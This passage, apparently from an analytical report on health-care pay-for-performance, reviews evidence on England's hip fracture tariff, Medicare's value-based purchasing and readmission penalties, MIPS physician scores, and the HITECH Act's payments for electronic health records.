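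O'Neill and colleagues looked for the effect inside England, where every hospital had the same audit and guidance. They compared 62 hospital trusts that received at least some tariff payments with 49 that received none, over the three years before April 2010 and the year after. Deaths in the two groups had not been moving in parallel before the tariff, so ordinary difference-in-differences could mislead. They therefore tried four methods, with these results in percentage points:

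| Method | Surgery within 48 hours | Deaths within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | +4.0 | −0.8 (significant) |
| Synthetic control | +4.8 | −0.5 |
| Interactive fixed effects | +6.5 (significant) | −1.2 (significant) |
| Generalised synthetic control | +5.9 (significant) | −0.6 |

The last two methods allow for hidden differences between hospitals whose effects change over time. The generalised synthetic control also allows the tariff to help some hospitals more than others, and it was the most reliable when O'Neill and colleagues tested all four methods on simulated data with known effects. They conclude that the tariff sped up surgery but that we cannot be confident it reduced deaths.

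Their result is less of a contradiction than it seems. All four estimates point towards fewer deaths, and they cover only the first year, when many hospitals were still reorganising. The 49 trusts without payments were also a poor control group, because they could have claimed the money and so faced much the same incentive as the others. If some of them were improving care in the hope of earning payments later, the comparison understates the effect. But hospitals with better facilities were more likely to take part, which could make the comparison overstate it.

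A 2021 study, *Learning from England's Best Practice Tariff*, used older American patients as the comparison, and its results also favoured the tariff. Like the Scottish study, it cannot separate the tariff's effect from that of England's audit, which the United States did not have either. On present evidence, the English package as a whole probably saved lives, but how much the tariff contributed is unknown.

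### What the tariff did differently

Under the tariff, a hospital's income rose with every patient who got the full set of care, whatever other hospitals did. Suppose a hospital treats 400 hip fractures a year. Giving full care to 40 more of those patients would earn it another £17,800, whether it started from 200 or 300. In Premier's original contest the same improvement might have earned nothing, and under the QOF's rules payment stops rising at the upper threshold.

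Paying for a whole bundle also leaves more room for improvement than paying for its parts. If a hospital delivers each of six items to 90% of its patients, and the misses are unrelated, only about 53% of patients get all six, though six separate indicators at 90% would suggest that little was left to improve. The drawback is that once a patient has waited 37 hours for surgery, the hospital has no financial reason to complete the rest of the bundle and has to rely on its staff to do so anyway.

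The choice of which care to reward also mattered. *Mortality Following Distal Femur Fractures Versus Proximal Femur Fractures in Elderly Population* describes strong evidence that prompt surgery and care by a mixed team reduce deaths in these patients. Some of the items that Premier and the QOF paid for were much less closely linked to survival. Hip fracture surgery is also a single episode in one hospital, so managers can see who was responsible for a delay and fix it by adding an operating session. A family practice trying to lower the blood pressure of hundreds of patients over many years has no such simple remedy.

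Finally, the specialist societies had begun auditing hip fracture care for their own purposes before payment depended on it. Hospital staff supplied the data and could still record care favourably, but researchers could check the results against death records, which hospitals cannot improve through their own reporting.

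## Medicare's compulsory programmes: purchasing, readmission penalties and physician scores

The Affordable Care Act, the American health reform of 2010, made pay-for-performance, which Premier had tested on volunteer hospitals, compulsory for nearly every general hospital in the country. Hospital Value-Based Purchasing moves money from hospitals with low scores to hospitals with high ones. The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program fines hospitals when too many patients come back within 30 days. A third programme cuts payments by 1% for the quarter of hospitals with the worst records on infections and injuries that patients get in hospital. Through the three programmes, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, can now withhold about 6% of a hospital's basic payments.

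### How value-based purchasing moves the money

CMS cuts the basic payment for every Medicare inpatient stay and puts the money in a pool. *Moneyball in Medicare* (Norton, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that the cut was 1% in fiscal 2013, which began in October 2012, and rose by 0.25 percentage points a year to 2% from fiscal 2017. CMS then pays the whole pool back to hospitals according to their scores. The programme is therefore budget-neutral, with penalties on some hospitals funding bonuses for others. In 2015, according to The Incidental Economist's *Pay for performance worked this time, right?*, 1,700 hospitals received a bonus and 1,360 a penalty.

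In fiscal 2015 a hospital's score combined 26 measures. Patients' ratings counted for 30% of the score, outcomes such as 30-day survival for 30%, processes of care for 20%, and the remaining 20% was based on Medicare's spending per patient from three days before admission to 30 days after discharge. On each measure a hospital earns points for achievement or improvement, whichever gives more.

Suppose that the median hospital keeps 86% of its heart attack patients alive for 30 days, and that the best tenth of hospitals average 88%. A hospital earns no achievement points below 86%, about 5 at 87%, and the full 10 at 88%. Improvement points depend on how far the hospital has moved from its own earlier rate towards 88%. A hospital that rose from 85% to 87% has covered two-thirds of that distance, which earns about 6 of the 9 points available. CMS uses the higher of the two scores, in this case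 6. For most measures, it calculates the median and the average of the best tenth from an earlier period, so hospitals know the targets in advance, which they did not in Premier's first contest.

CMS adds up the points, weights them, and turns the total score into a change in payment:

change in payment (%) = cut × rate × (score ÷ 100) − cut

In fiscal 2015, Medicare's hospital purchasing programme withheld 1.5% of participating hospitals' payments. Each hospital got back that 1.5% multiplied by its score, as a fraction of 100, and by a rate of 2.58. A hospital with a score of 50 got back about 1.9%, a net gain of 0.4%, or roughly $170,000 on $40 million of Medicare payments. The break-even score was about 39. Actual results ranged from a loss of 1.24% to a gain of 2.09%.

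### Whether purchasing improved care

Nearly every hospital was in the programme, so researchers had few others to compare. A 2016 BMJ study by Figueroa and colleagues compared 2,919 hospitals in the programme with 1,348 exempt ones. Nearly all the exempt hospitals were critical access hospitals, small rural hospitals that Medicare pays differently, and the rest were in Maryland, which has its own payment system. The study covered about 2.4 million patients admitted with heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia between 2008 and 2013. In the programme's hospitals, the death rate fell by 0.13 percentage points a quarter before the programme began and by 0.03 points a quarter afterwards. In the exempt hospitals, it fell by 0.14 points a quarter before and 0.01 points a quarter after. The difference between the two slowdowns, 0.03 points a quarter, was not statistically significant. Hospitals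 that had started with poor results did no better than the rest.

Andrew Ryan, who also led the study of the QOF and deaths, published a longer evaluation with other colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2017. They followed hospitals for the programme's first four years and matched them with critical access hospitals with similar earlier scores. The table gives the difference-in-differences estimates. The first two are in standard deviations, which measure how widely hospitals' scores are spread, and the others are in percentage points.

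| Measure | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical processes | +0.08 | −0.14 to +0.30 |
| Patients' experience | −0.09 | −0.31 to +0.12 |
| Deaths after heart attack | −0.28 | −1.72 to +1.15 |
| Deaths after heart failure | −0.21 | −0.53 to +0.11 |
| Deaths after pneumonia | −0.43 | −0.71 to −0.15 |

The pneumonia result is not trivial. About 11% of these patients died within 30 days, so a fall of 0.43 points means about 4% fewer deaths. But it is one significant result out of five, and hospitals have some freedom in deciding whom to record as having pneumonia. The heart attack result is almost uninformative, because small rural hospitals treat few heart attacks and some comparison groups were tiny, the smallest with 31 hospitals.

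In AHA (2017), Nancy Foster, a vice president of the American Hospital Association, explained the weak results by noting that the programme's early measures had been public for several years before any money depended on them. If publication had already produced the easy gains, Medicare was paying for improvement that had already happened. Premier's bonus had the same problem.

Both studies have weak comparison groups. Banerjee, McCormick and colleagues (2019), in *Association between degree of exposure to the Hospital Value Based Purchasing Program*, note that critical access hospitals do not have to report their results, so those that do may be unusual, and that Maryland had introduced similar incentives. They instead compared hospitals within the programme. Medicare patients accounted for an average of 61% of inpatient days at 540 hospitals and 41% at the other 1,362, so a Medicare bonus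 or penalty should matter more to the first group. Between 2009 and 2016, deaths from the three conditions changed by nearly the same amount in both groups, with differences of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.11 points, none significant.

This design avoids odd comparison hospitals, but both groups had money at stake. With 2% of Medicare payments at risk, the first group stood to lose about 1.2% of its inpatient income and the second about 0.8%. If the smaller threat works nearly as well as the larger one, the comparison would show little or no effect even if the programme had saved lives in both groups.

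### Hospitals with nothing to gain

A hospital's marginal incentive, the amount it earns by doing slightly better, may matter more than the size of the whole penalty. Norton's group calculated this incentive for hospitals in Michigan by adding one imaginary death to each hospital's record and working out the loss in later payments. One more death would have cost nothing at 17 of 50 hospitals for heart attacks, 33 of 73 for heart failure and 25 of 75 for pneumonia. These hospitals were mostly near the top or bottom of the rankings, where a small change earns or loses no points. At other hospitals, one more death could cost as much as $44,683.

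Norton, Lawton and Li (2020), in *Moneyball in Medicare*, then tested whether hospitals responded to their marginal incentives, using data on about 2,700 hospitals from 2015 to 2018. For three survival measures and the spending measure, hospitals with any marginal incentive generally improved more the next year than those with none. The size of the incentive also mattered, but the difference between having none and having some was large. Over 30% of hospitals had no incentive to improve heart attack survival. Norton and colleagues recommend giving nearly all hospitals some incentive, even a small one.

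This result could partly reflect chance. Hospitals at the top of the table gain nothing by improving, but they also tend to slip the next year because part of their high score was luck. Norton and colleagues adjusted for each hospital's starting score, which should remove some of this effect but perhaps not all of it. Their finding also concerns differences between hospitals in the programme, so it is compatible with the programme having little or no effect on hospitals as a whole.

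Healthcare Economist quotes a passage in which Ryan's group suggested that a design with simpler criteria and larger sums might have worked better, and the readmissions programme had both features.

### How the readmission penalty works

Medicare pays a hospital a set sum for each stay, so a readmitted patient used to bring in a second payment. Ody and Cutler (2019), in *The Medical Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, report that roughly 20% of Medicare admissions lead to another within 30 days. Congress wanted hospitals with too many readmissions to lose money on them. Penalties began in October 2012 for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. CMS later added chronic lung disease, hip and knee replacement, and coronary bypass surgery.

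CMS works out the penalty in four steps:

1. It counts the patients with each condition who returned to any hospital within 30 days of discharge, originally over three years.
2. It estimates two numbers with a statistical model that allows for patients' age, sex and recorded illnesses. The predicted number is the readmissions to be expected of this hospital, given its own record. The expected number is what an average hospital would have had with the same patients. Predicted divided by expected is the excess readmission ratio.
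3. Where the ratio is above 1, it multiplies the excess by Medicare's basic payments to the hospital for that condition. A ratio below 1 counts as zero, so good results for one condition cannot offset bad results for another.
4. It adds up these sums and divides by the hospital's basic payments for all conditions. The result is the percentage that CMS takes off every Medicare payment in the coming year, up to a cap. The cap was 1% in fiscal 2013 and has been 3% since fiscal 2015.

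Suppose a hospital treats 500 Medicare patients with heart failure a year at $10,000 each. An average hospital would have 100 of them readmitted within 30 days, and this one is predicted to have 110. Its ratio is 1.10, so the excess is 10% of its $5 million for heart failure, or $500,000. For pneumonia its ratio is 1.04 on payments of $4 million, which adds $160,000. Its heart attack ratio is 0.95, which adds nothing. If its basic Medicare payments total $100 million, it loses $660,000, or 0.66% of them. The cap would limit the penalty to $3 million.

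The ten extra heart failure readmissions brought in $100,000 and cost the hospital $500,000 in penalties. The penalty is five times the payment because CMS applies the excess to all heart failure payments, including those for first admissions, and the expected readmission rate is one in five. For an operation after which one patient in 20 is expected to be readmitted, the penalty is 20 times the payment. The incentive is therefore much stronger than the 3% cap suggests. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, has long argued that the penalty is too large.

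Most hospitals are penalised because the rule covers six conditions and has penalties but no bonuses. About half of hospitals do worse than average on any one condition, and few do better than average on all six. In 2019, 82% of hospitals were penalised, according to *Leveraging deep survival models to predict quality of care risk*.

The first penalties were also based on old data. The data covered July 2008 to June 2011, according to *Reducing Heart Failure Hospital Readmissions*, so 21 of the 36 months came before the law existed. The delay persisted in fiscal 2020, when payments reflected readmissions between July 2015 and June 2018, according to *High-Performing and Low-Performing Hospitals Across Medicare Value-Based Payment Programs*.

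### How far readmissions fell

In *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, Zuckerman, Sheingold and colleagues (2016) at the US health department published the figures that established the programme's reputation. Across 3,387 hospitals, the readmission rate for the three original conditions, adjusted for how ill patients were, fell from 21.5% in 2007–08 to 17.8% in 2014–15. For other conditions it fell from 15.3% to 13.1%. Their interrupted time series divides the fall into three periods, and the table converts their monthly slopes into percentage points a year.

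| Period | Penalised conditions | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law, October 2007 to March 2010 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Law passed but no penalties yet, April 2010 to September 2012 | −1.24 | −0.73 |
| After penalties began, October 2012 to May 2015 | −0.06 | −0.05 |

Hospitals apparently responded to the announcement rather than to the penalties, which makes sense because admissions in 2010 and 2011 would count towards later fines. The programme could also explain why other conditions improved, since a hospital that starts telephoning heart patients after they go home may well telephone everybody. But a national change unrelated to the programme would also affect all conditions at once.

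One such change, identified later, was to the electronic form that hospitals use to list each patient's diagnoses when they bill Medicare. The form had room for at most nine or ten diagnoses until the end of 2010, and a new version allowed 25 from January 2011. Ody, Msall and colleagues found in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions* that 81% of admissions in November 2010 listed nine or ten diagnoses, while 70% in January 2011 listed eleven or more.

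Recording more diagnoses lowers a hospital's adjusted readmission rate even if nothing changes for the patients. The adjusted rate is the average rate multiplied by actual readmissions and divided by the readmissions predicted from patients' recorded illnesses. Suppose the average, actual and predicted rates are all 20%, so the adjusted rate is also 20%. If staff record more diagnoses for the same patients, the predicted rate may rise to 21%. The adjusted rate then falls to 20 × 20 ÷ 21, or about 19%, although just as many patients return.

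Ody and colleagues recalculated the readmission rates using only the first nine diagnoses on each bill. This lowered the estimated decline beyond the earlier trend, for the period between the law and the first penalties, from 1.04 points a year to 0.54, a reduction of 48%. In an earlier study, Ibrahim and colleagues had attributed 63% of the decline to coding. Advisory Board (2019) quotes Ibrahim as concluding that the programme reduced readmissions by "maybe half the magnitude we think."

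Ody and colleagues then questioned the comparison with other conditions, because high readmission rates tend to fall by more points than low ones, whatever the cause. In Zuckerman's figures, the rate fell by 3.7 points for the penalised conditions and 2.2 points for the others, but the falls are much closer as percentages of the starting rates, at 17% and 14%. Measured as percentages, with the coding change removed, the penalised conditions did not improve significantly more than other conditions at the same hospitals. Nor did they improve more than the same conditions at critical access hospitals, which are exempt from the penalties.

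After the coding correction, readmission rates still fell by 1.35 points in 30 months. Ody and colleagues suggest that the programme either did nothing or reduced readmissions everywhere by about half as much as earlier studies had claimed. Difference-in-differences cannot distinguish between these explanations because it subtracts any change common to both groups, including any improvement the programme caused in exempt and untargeted care.

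Raw readmission rates, which coding does not affect, give some indication of whether the improvement was real. MedPAC found that the rate for all conditions fell from 16.7% in 2010 to 15.6% in 2016, with most of the improvement before 2014. It also thinks that some patients really were sicker. Admissions per person fell by 9.1% for heart failure and 21.9% for pneumonia between 2010 and 2017, probably because doctors treated milder cases outside hospital. A falling raw rate among sicker patients suggests some real improvement, though MedPAC acknowledges that it cannot say how much.

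### Coding as a way to win

Ody and colleagues do not think the coding change was gaming. Its timing matches the new form, which could raise scores without anyone intending it. The programme's formula also relies mostly on diagnoses from the year before the stay, so a hospital could gain little by exaggerating a patient's illness at admission.

The financial motive for recording more diagnoses is clearer elsewhere in Medicare. In 1988 a rule change raised the extra payment for treating patients with complications. Leemore Dafny showed in 2005 that hospitals then recorded more patients as having complications where the price difference had grown most, with little sign that they gave those patients more care. MedPAC likewise expects hospitals to code more fully when quality scores and payments depend on it. This is hard to police because the fuller list of diagnoses may be accurate. Under exception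 reporting in the QOF, by contrast, a doctor has to give a reason for removing each patient.

Changing how patients are classified can distort a score even when the change is honest. In 2016 new instructions required hospitals to record patients who had both a flare-up of chronic lung disease and a chest infection under chronic lung disease rather than pneumonia. The following year, admissions for chronic lung disease rose by 71,000 and admissions for pneumonia fell by 50,000. Reported death rates rose for both conditions, while the rate for the two combined fell from 14.0% to 13.9%.

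Moving patients from one diagnosis group to another can raise the death rate in both if their risk of death lies between the two groups' averages. Take 1,000 pneumonia patients, of whom 800 have an 18% risk of death and 200 have a 10% risk, and 1,000 lung disease patients with an 8% risk. Moving the 200 to the lung disease group raises the pneumonia death rate from 16.4% to 18% and the lung disease rate from 8% to 8.3%, though the same people die. Anyone comparing hospitals' pneumonia deaths across those years, including for a bonus, would have to correct for the shift.

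### Returning patients whom nobody counted

A hospital can also keep a returning patient in a bed under observation, where staff monitor them while deciding whether admission is necessary. Medicare treats observation as outpatient care, so it does not count as a readmission.

Zuckerman and colleagues found that, for the penalised conditions, the share of patients placed under observation within 30 days of discharge rose from 2.6% to 4.7%. Woolhandler, Himmelstein and colleagues (2016), in *The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, compared this 2.1-point rise with the 3.7-point fall in readmissions and disputed the conclusion that the two were unrelated.

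Zuckerman and colleagues argued first that observation was already rising before the law and did not rise significantly faster when the law passed. For the penalised conditions, the rise did speed up after penalties began, from about 0.3 points a year to 0.4, so the penalties may explain some of the increase. But observation also rose by 1.7 points for other conditions over the same years, which suggests that most of the increase had another cause. Their second argument, that hospitals where observation grew most were not the ones where readmissions fell most, is less convincing. An average hospital discharged about 25 patients a month with the penalised conditions, so a single patient can move its monthly rate by 4 points, and noise on that scale would hide a moderate link.

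Adding the readmission and observation-stay rates gives a rough total for returns to hospital, though it counts a few patients twice. This total fell from 24.1% to 22.5% for the penalised conditions and from 17.8% to 17.3% for others. If every extra observation stay had replaced a readmission, returns would still have fallen, but by less than half the published fall in readmissions.

The programme's figures also leave out patients whose first stay is for observation. Healthcare Dive reports a study of emergency department visits in which 43% of the resulting hospital stays in 2015 were for observation. Over the study period, returns within 30 days fell from 17.8% to 15.5% after inpatient stays and rose from 10.9% to 14.8% after observation stays. Part of that pattern could come from hospitals placing sicker people under observation. *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program and Observation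 Hospitalizations* cites findings on both sides of this question and describes a two-tier system in which Medicare counts inpatient stays but not observation stays.

### Deaths after discharge

A more serious worry is that hospitals turned away patients who needed to be readmitted. Wadhera and colleagues examined this in *JAMA* in 2018, using about 8 million Medicare stays between 2005 and 2015. They divided the years into four 30-month periods, two before the law and two after, and compared the percentage-point changes between successive periods in the share of patients who died within 30 days of discharge.

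| Change from the previous period | Heart failure | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law | +0.27 | +0.04 |
| After the law passed | +0.49 | +0.26 |
| After penalties began | +0.52 | +0.44 |

Deaths after heart attacks did not follow this pattern. The increase in deaths for heart failure and pneumonia was mostly among patients who were not readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were avoiding readmissions.

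An increase in patients going home to die could also produce these figures. MedPAC found that the share of heart failure patients discharged to hospice care rose by 1.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2017. Wadhera's design has no comparison group, and it assumes that the change between the two early periods would have repeated itself. Heart failure deaths were already rising, so the result depends heavily on whether that rise was steady or speeding up. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) tracked monthly trends for the same three conditions and found no change in them when the law passed or when penalties began. Banerjee and colleagues also found no link between hospitals' readmission rates and their death rates.

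MedPAC found that deaths, adjusted for illness, fell for every condition it examined. This is only partly reassuring, because longer diagnosis lists lower adjusted death rates just as they lower adjusted readmission rates. MedPAC's unadjusted figures are better evidence. Heart failure deaths rose slightly until 2015 and were back at their 2011 level by 2017, which makes lasting harm on a large scale unlikely, particularly if patients had become sicker. But nobody has ruled out a small increase in deaths among heart failure patients.

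The best evidence that care improved comes from a 2021 study of the programme by the economist Atul Gupta, published in the *American Economic Review*. He compared hospitals by how strong an incentive the penalty gave them, which depended on where they stood when the law passed. He attributed about two-thirds of the fall in readmissions to hospitals' response to the penalty, and found that deaths also fell. About half of the response came from better care, and the rest from hospitals changing which returning patients they admitted.

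Gupta's comparison avoids the problems with exempt hospitals and untargeted conditions, and a national change in coding affects penalised and unpenalised hospitals roughly equally. But hospitals with unusually high readmission rates tend to drift back towards the average without any penalty, and the estimate depends on allowing correctly for that drift. Even so, the comparison makes it less likely that the programme did nothing. If Gupta is right, about a third of the recorded fall in readmissions reflects better care, a much smaller improvement than was first announced.

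Some policymakers want to extend the readmission penalties to every condition that hospitals treat, according to *The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (2019), while many clinicians and researchers are sceptical. *Combined impact of Medicare's hospital pay for performance programs* studied all three hospital programmes together, using records from 14 states between 2007 and 2016, and found no consistent improvement.

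### Scores for individual physicians

Congress extended the idea to doctors' fees in 2015 with the Merit-based Incentive Payment System (MIPS), which first changed payments in 2019. Each clinician or practice gets a score out of 100. Quality and cost now count for 30 points each, use of electronic records for 25, and activities meant to improve care for 15. A clinician who scores below 75, the current threshold, loses up to 9% of Medicare fees two years later, and one who scores above it is paid more.

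The gains have been small because MIPS, like hospital purchasing, has to fund its bonuses from its penalties. CMS set the early thresholds so low that about 98% of participants earned a bonus for 2018. With almost no one penalized, the largest bonus was under 2%. Doctors also choose which quality measures to report, usually six from a list of about 200, so they can pick the ones on which they already do well.

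Bond and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2022) tested whether the scores reflect good care by linking the 2019 scores of 80,246 primary care physicians to the records of 3.4 million Medicare patients. Physicians with low scores (30 or less) did worse than those with high scores (above 75) on three of five process measures. For example, 58.2% of the low scorers' eligible patients had breast screening, compared with 70.4% of the high scorers'. Low scorers did slightly better on the other two, flu vaccination and asking about smoking.

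The results for patients were just as mixed. Low scorers' patients had more hospital admissions than high scorers' patients (255 per 1,000 compared with 225) but fewer emergency visits (308 compared with 316). Admissions for four conditions that good primary care can keep out of hospital did not differ significantly. When Bond and colleagues ranked physicians on a combination of outcomes, 19% of the low scorers were in the best fifth and 21% of the high scorers were in the worst fifth, close to the 20% expected in each if scores were unrelated to outcomes.

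Low scorers with good outcomes tended to treat sicker and poorer patients than low scorers with bad outcomes. Many may have worked in practices that lacked the staff to report well. The study compares doctors in a single year, so it cannot show whether MIPS changed anyone's care, but it does show that the payments often go to the wrong people, which weakens any incentive. Khullar and colleagues interviewed managers at 30 practices and estimated that taking part in 2019 cost about $12,800 per physician and took more than 200 hours of work per physician. Congress's Medicare advisers recommended abolishing the system in 2018, but Congress kept it.

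### Hospitals that serve poorer patients

Whether a patient returns to hospital depends partly on housing, money and help at home, but the readmissions formula does not adjust for these. Ody and colleagues note that the penalties at first fell on hospitals with mostly poor patients, which often have little money to spare. Safety-net hospitals, which treat the most poor and uninsured patients, also did worse under the purchasing programme. In fiscal 2015, 43% of them received a bonus, compared with 61% of other hospitals.

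Adjusting for poverty would be fairer to these hospitals, but it could also hide worse care for poor people by setting a lower standard for them. Congress chose a compromise, and since fiscal 2019 CMS has sorted hospitals into five groups by the share of their patients who also qualify for Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. It compares each hospital's ratio with the median of its group instead of with 1. If the median in the poorest group is 1.03, a hospital there with a ratio of 1.05 is penalised for an excess of 0.02 rather than 0.05. CMS then scales the penalties so that the total stays the same, so hospitals with richer patients pay more.

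The feared harm to patients has mostly not appeared in the data. AJMC's *Medicare Value-Based Purchasing Program Yields Comparable 30-Day Mortality Rates Across Hospitals* reports a 2024 study by Kyalwazi and colleagues of 2,908 hospitals, of which 592 treated high proportions of Black patients. After value-based purchasing began, deaths from the three conditions followed similar trends in both groups of hospitals. Pneumonia was again the exception, as the gap in deaths between Black and white adults widened. Safety-net hospitals also seem to respond to incentives about as much as others do, according to Norton's 2020 paper, so the unfairness is mainly in which hospitals lose money.

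### The rules in 2025 and 2026

MedPAC proposed in 2019 to merge the hospital programmes into one, with a few measures covering all conditions, targets fixed in advance, and no heavier weight on readmissions than on deaths or patients' experience. CMS still kept them separate in its hospital rules of summer 2025. Outcomes, patients' experience, safety and spending now each make up a quarter of the purchasing programme's score, and CMS has dropped most of the original process measures. It had planned to give extra points from fiscal 2026 to hospitals that do well while treating many poor patients, but cancelled the plan in the 2025 rules.

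The larger change is to readmissions. CMS had counted only patients in traditional Medicare, although about half of those eligible have moved to private plans that Medicare funds. The 2025 rules add private-plan patients from fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, and shorten the measurement period from three years to two. Counting more patients should make each hospital's ratio depend less on luck. But as long as CMS multiplies the excess by traditional Medicare payments alone, each excess readmission will cost the hospital less. In the earlier example, a hospital with as many private-plan patients as traditional ones would lose about $25,000 for each excess readmission instead of $50,000.

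In January 2026 CMS also began a compulsory scheme that holds about 740 hospitals responsible for the cost and quality of five kinds of operation, including hip fracture repair, until 30 days after the patient leaves hospital.

CMS decided in 2025 to keep the threshold for physicians' MIPS scores at 75 points for the next three years. It is also encouraging doctors to report on sets of measures designed for their specialty. From January 2027, CMS will score specialists in selected areas who treat heart failure or low back pain on a fixed list of measures, comparing them with others in the same specialty. From 2029, it will raise or lower their fees by up to 9% based on those scores.

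## Paying hospitals to adopt a technology: electronic health records in the United States

The 25 points that MIPS awards for using electronic records remain from a much larger programme that paid American hospitals and doctors to buy the software. Congress created that programme in February 2009, when few hospitals had even a basic electronic system, by passing the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act, which made up to $27 billion available.

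The economic case for a subsidy is that the hospital buys the system but does not get most of the benefit. Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues (2014), in *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals*, explain that an advanced system usually costs a hospital more than $10 million, while much of any saving from better care goes to insurers, none of which gains enough to pay for the system on its own. They also suggest that uptake may have been slow because hospitals doubted the software was worth the money and were waiting for it to improve, in which case a subsidy might only get them to buy too early.

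### The payments and their conditions

To earn a payment, hospitals and doctors had to use certified software and declare each year that they had met a list of objectives for its "meaningful use". These included recording patients' medications, allergies and smoking status. Hospitals also had to order drugs by computer for more than 30% of the patients taking any.

A doctor could earn up to $43,720 over five years from Medicare or $63,750 over six years from Medicaid, according to the Justice Department's *United States' Complaint in Intervention*, filed in 2017 against a software company. Hospitals could collect from both programmes. A hospital's payment depended on how many patients it admitted and how many of them Medicare or Medicaid covered, and it shrank each year by a quarter of the original sum. A hospital that received $2 million from Medicare in the first year would get $5 million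 over four years. Hospitals that had bought their systems before 2009 also qualified.

From October 2014, Medicare penalized hospitals that were not meaningful users by cutting the yearly increase in their payment rates, by a quarter at first and later by three-quarters. In the first year, a hospital due a 2.4% increase would have received 1.8% instead.

The conditions were meant to tighten in stages. Stage 1 began in 2011 and focused on capturing and sharing data. Stage 2, from 2014, focused on more advanced clinical processes, and Stage 3, from 2016, on better outcomes, according to *Permenter v. eClinical Works LLC* (M.D. Ga.). In Stage 1 a doctor generally had to meet 15 core objectives and 5 of 10 optional ones. Stage 2 required 17 core objectives and 3 of 6 optional ones, until CMS replaced the core and optional lists with a single set of objectives in 2015.

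By October 2018 Medicare had paid $24.8 billion in incentives (CMS, *Promoting Interoperability (PI) Program Medicare Incentive Payments*, 2018). Medicaid paid another $13.1 billion (CMS, *Promoting Interoperability (PI) Program Medicaid Incentive Payments*, 2018), bringing the total to about $38 billion. Hospitals received $21.8 billion of this, and doctors and other professionals received $16.2 billion.

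At least $27 billion of the $38 billion paid for acquiring the software or using it at the most basic level. Medicaid paid providers $7.2 billion just for adopting, installing or upgrading a certified system. Medicare paid $20.1 billion for Stage 1, the most basic level of use, and $4.7 billion for Stage 2, according to CMS (2017). Medicare's bonuses were in their last year when the rules began to focus on outcomes.

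### How much adoption the payments caused

Adoption rose steeply after 2010, but the payments may not explain all of the rise, because the whole country was also buying more computers. Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017), in *Health Affairs*, compared hospitals that were eligible for the payments with hospitals that Congress had left out. Short-term general hospitals were eligible, while rehabilitation, psychiatric and long-term care hospitals were not (American Hospital Association, 2016). The study covered 4,268 eligible and 851 ineligible hospitals from 2008 to 2015 (University of Michigan, *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results*, 2017). The table shows the annual rise, in percentage points, in the share of hospitals with electronic records.

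| | 2008–10 | 2011–15 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 | 14.2 | +11.0 |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 | 3.3 | +3.2 |

The published estimate of the difference between the two changes was 7.9 percentage points a year. About 15% of eligible hospitals had electronic records in 2010. Adding 14.2 points a year for five years would bring that to 86%, close to the 84% a government survey found in 2015. Without the extra 7.9 points a year, the share would have reached about 47%.

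This is a large effect by the standards of pay-for-performance, and it would take a very large bias to explain all of it. The estimate is still uncertain, because ineligible hospitals, such as psychiatric hospitals, have different patients and need different software. Before the payments, adoption was also already rising by 3.2 percentage points a year in eligible hospitals and hardly at all in the others. New technologies often spread slowly until enough buyers have them and then spread quickly, and eligible hospitals may have been nearer that point in 2010. Adler-Milstein and Jha acknowledge that the groups differ and that they could not separate the effect of the payments from that of other parts of the Act, such as the certification programme and the regional centres that helped providers install systems.

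Dranove and colleagues estimated a smaller effect with a different method. They used each independent hospital's patient numbers from before the Act to calculate the payments it could expect, then estimated how those expected payments affected its decision to buy. They counted a hospital as an adopter from the year it signed a contract for either of two advanced systems, one for doctors' notes and one for doctors' orders. The share of adopters rose from 48% in 2008 to 77% in 2011. They estimate that without the payments it would have reached 67% in 2011 and 77% by 2013.

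They estimated that each additional adopter cost $48 million, several times the price of a system, because the government also paid hospitals that would have bought one anyway. Of every 77 hospitals with an advanced system in 2011, only 10 had one because of the Act.

Adler-Milstein and Jha's figures imply a much lower cost. The Act paid hospitals $20.9 billion through 2015, and an extra 40 percentage points among 4,268 hospitals is about 1,700 more adopters, or roughly $12 million each. The estimates differ partly because Dranove and colleagues' data end in 2011, when Medicare had only just begun to pay. They also counted signed contracts, while Adler-Milstein and Jha used the American Hospital Association's yearly survey, in which hospitals reported the systems they had. Comparing hospitals by the size of their expected payments may also miss effects common to all of them, such as the threat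 of penalties. The payments clearly sped up adoption, probably by more than two years for many hospitals, but neither study shows how many would never have bought a system without the payments.

The evidence that the Act worked for doctors is weaker, although they received $16 billion. Adler-Milstein and Jha note that earlier analyses of outpatient care had found no effect. According to Healthcare Dive, they suggest that hospital software was more mature than software for doctors' offices, and that hospitals better understood the complicated payment rules.

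### Owning a system and using it well

Many hospitals that had bought a system could do little with it. In 2012, 44% of hospitals had at least a basic system, but only 5.1% could meet the Stage 2 criteria, according to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Adoption Of Electronic Health Records Grows Rapidly* (2013). In 2013, the figures were 59% and 5.8%. In 2014, when Stage 2 began, 75% had a basic system and 40.5% could meet the core Stage 2 criteria (Mathias, 2015). That one-year jump suggests that payments or the approaching penalties could also get hospitals to switch on more functions when the rules named them.

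It is much less clear whether patients benefited. *Association of Electronic Health Record Use Above Meaningful Use Thresholds* reports that reaching meaningful use had no measurable effect on spending per patient or hospitals' operating margins, and that studies of patient satisfaction have conflicting results. The evidence on safety is stronger, but most of it comes from comparing hospitals with full electronic records to hospitals with few or none. Large urban teaching hospitals tended to qualify first, so these comparisons may partly reflect their other advantages.

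*The Impact of Health Information Sharing on Hospital Costs* is somewhat more favourable. Most of the research it reviews found benefits such as fewer complications and fewer unnecessary tests. But one study found no effect on quality or cost, and another found that costs rose, especially in places with little computing expertise. Health gains as large as the gain in adoption are hard to find in this literature.

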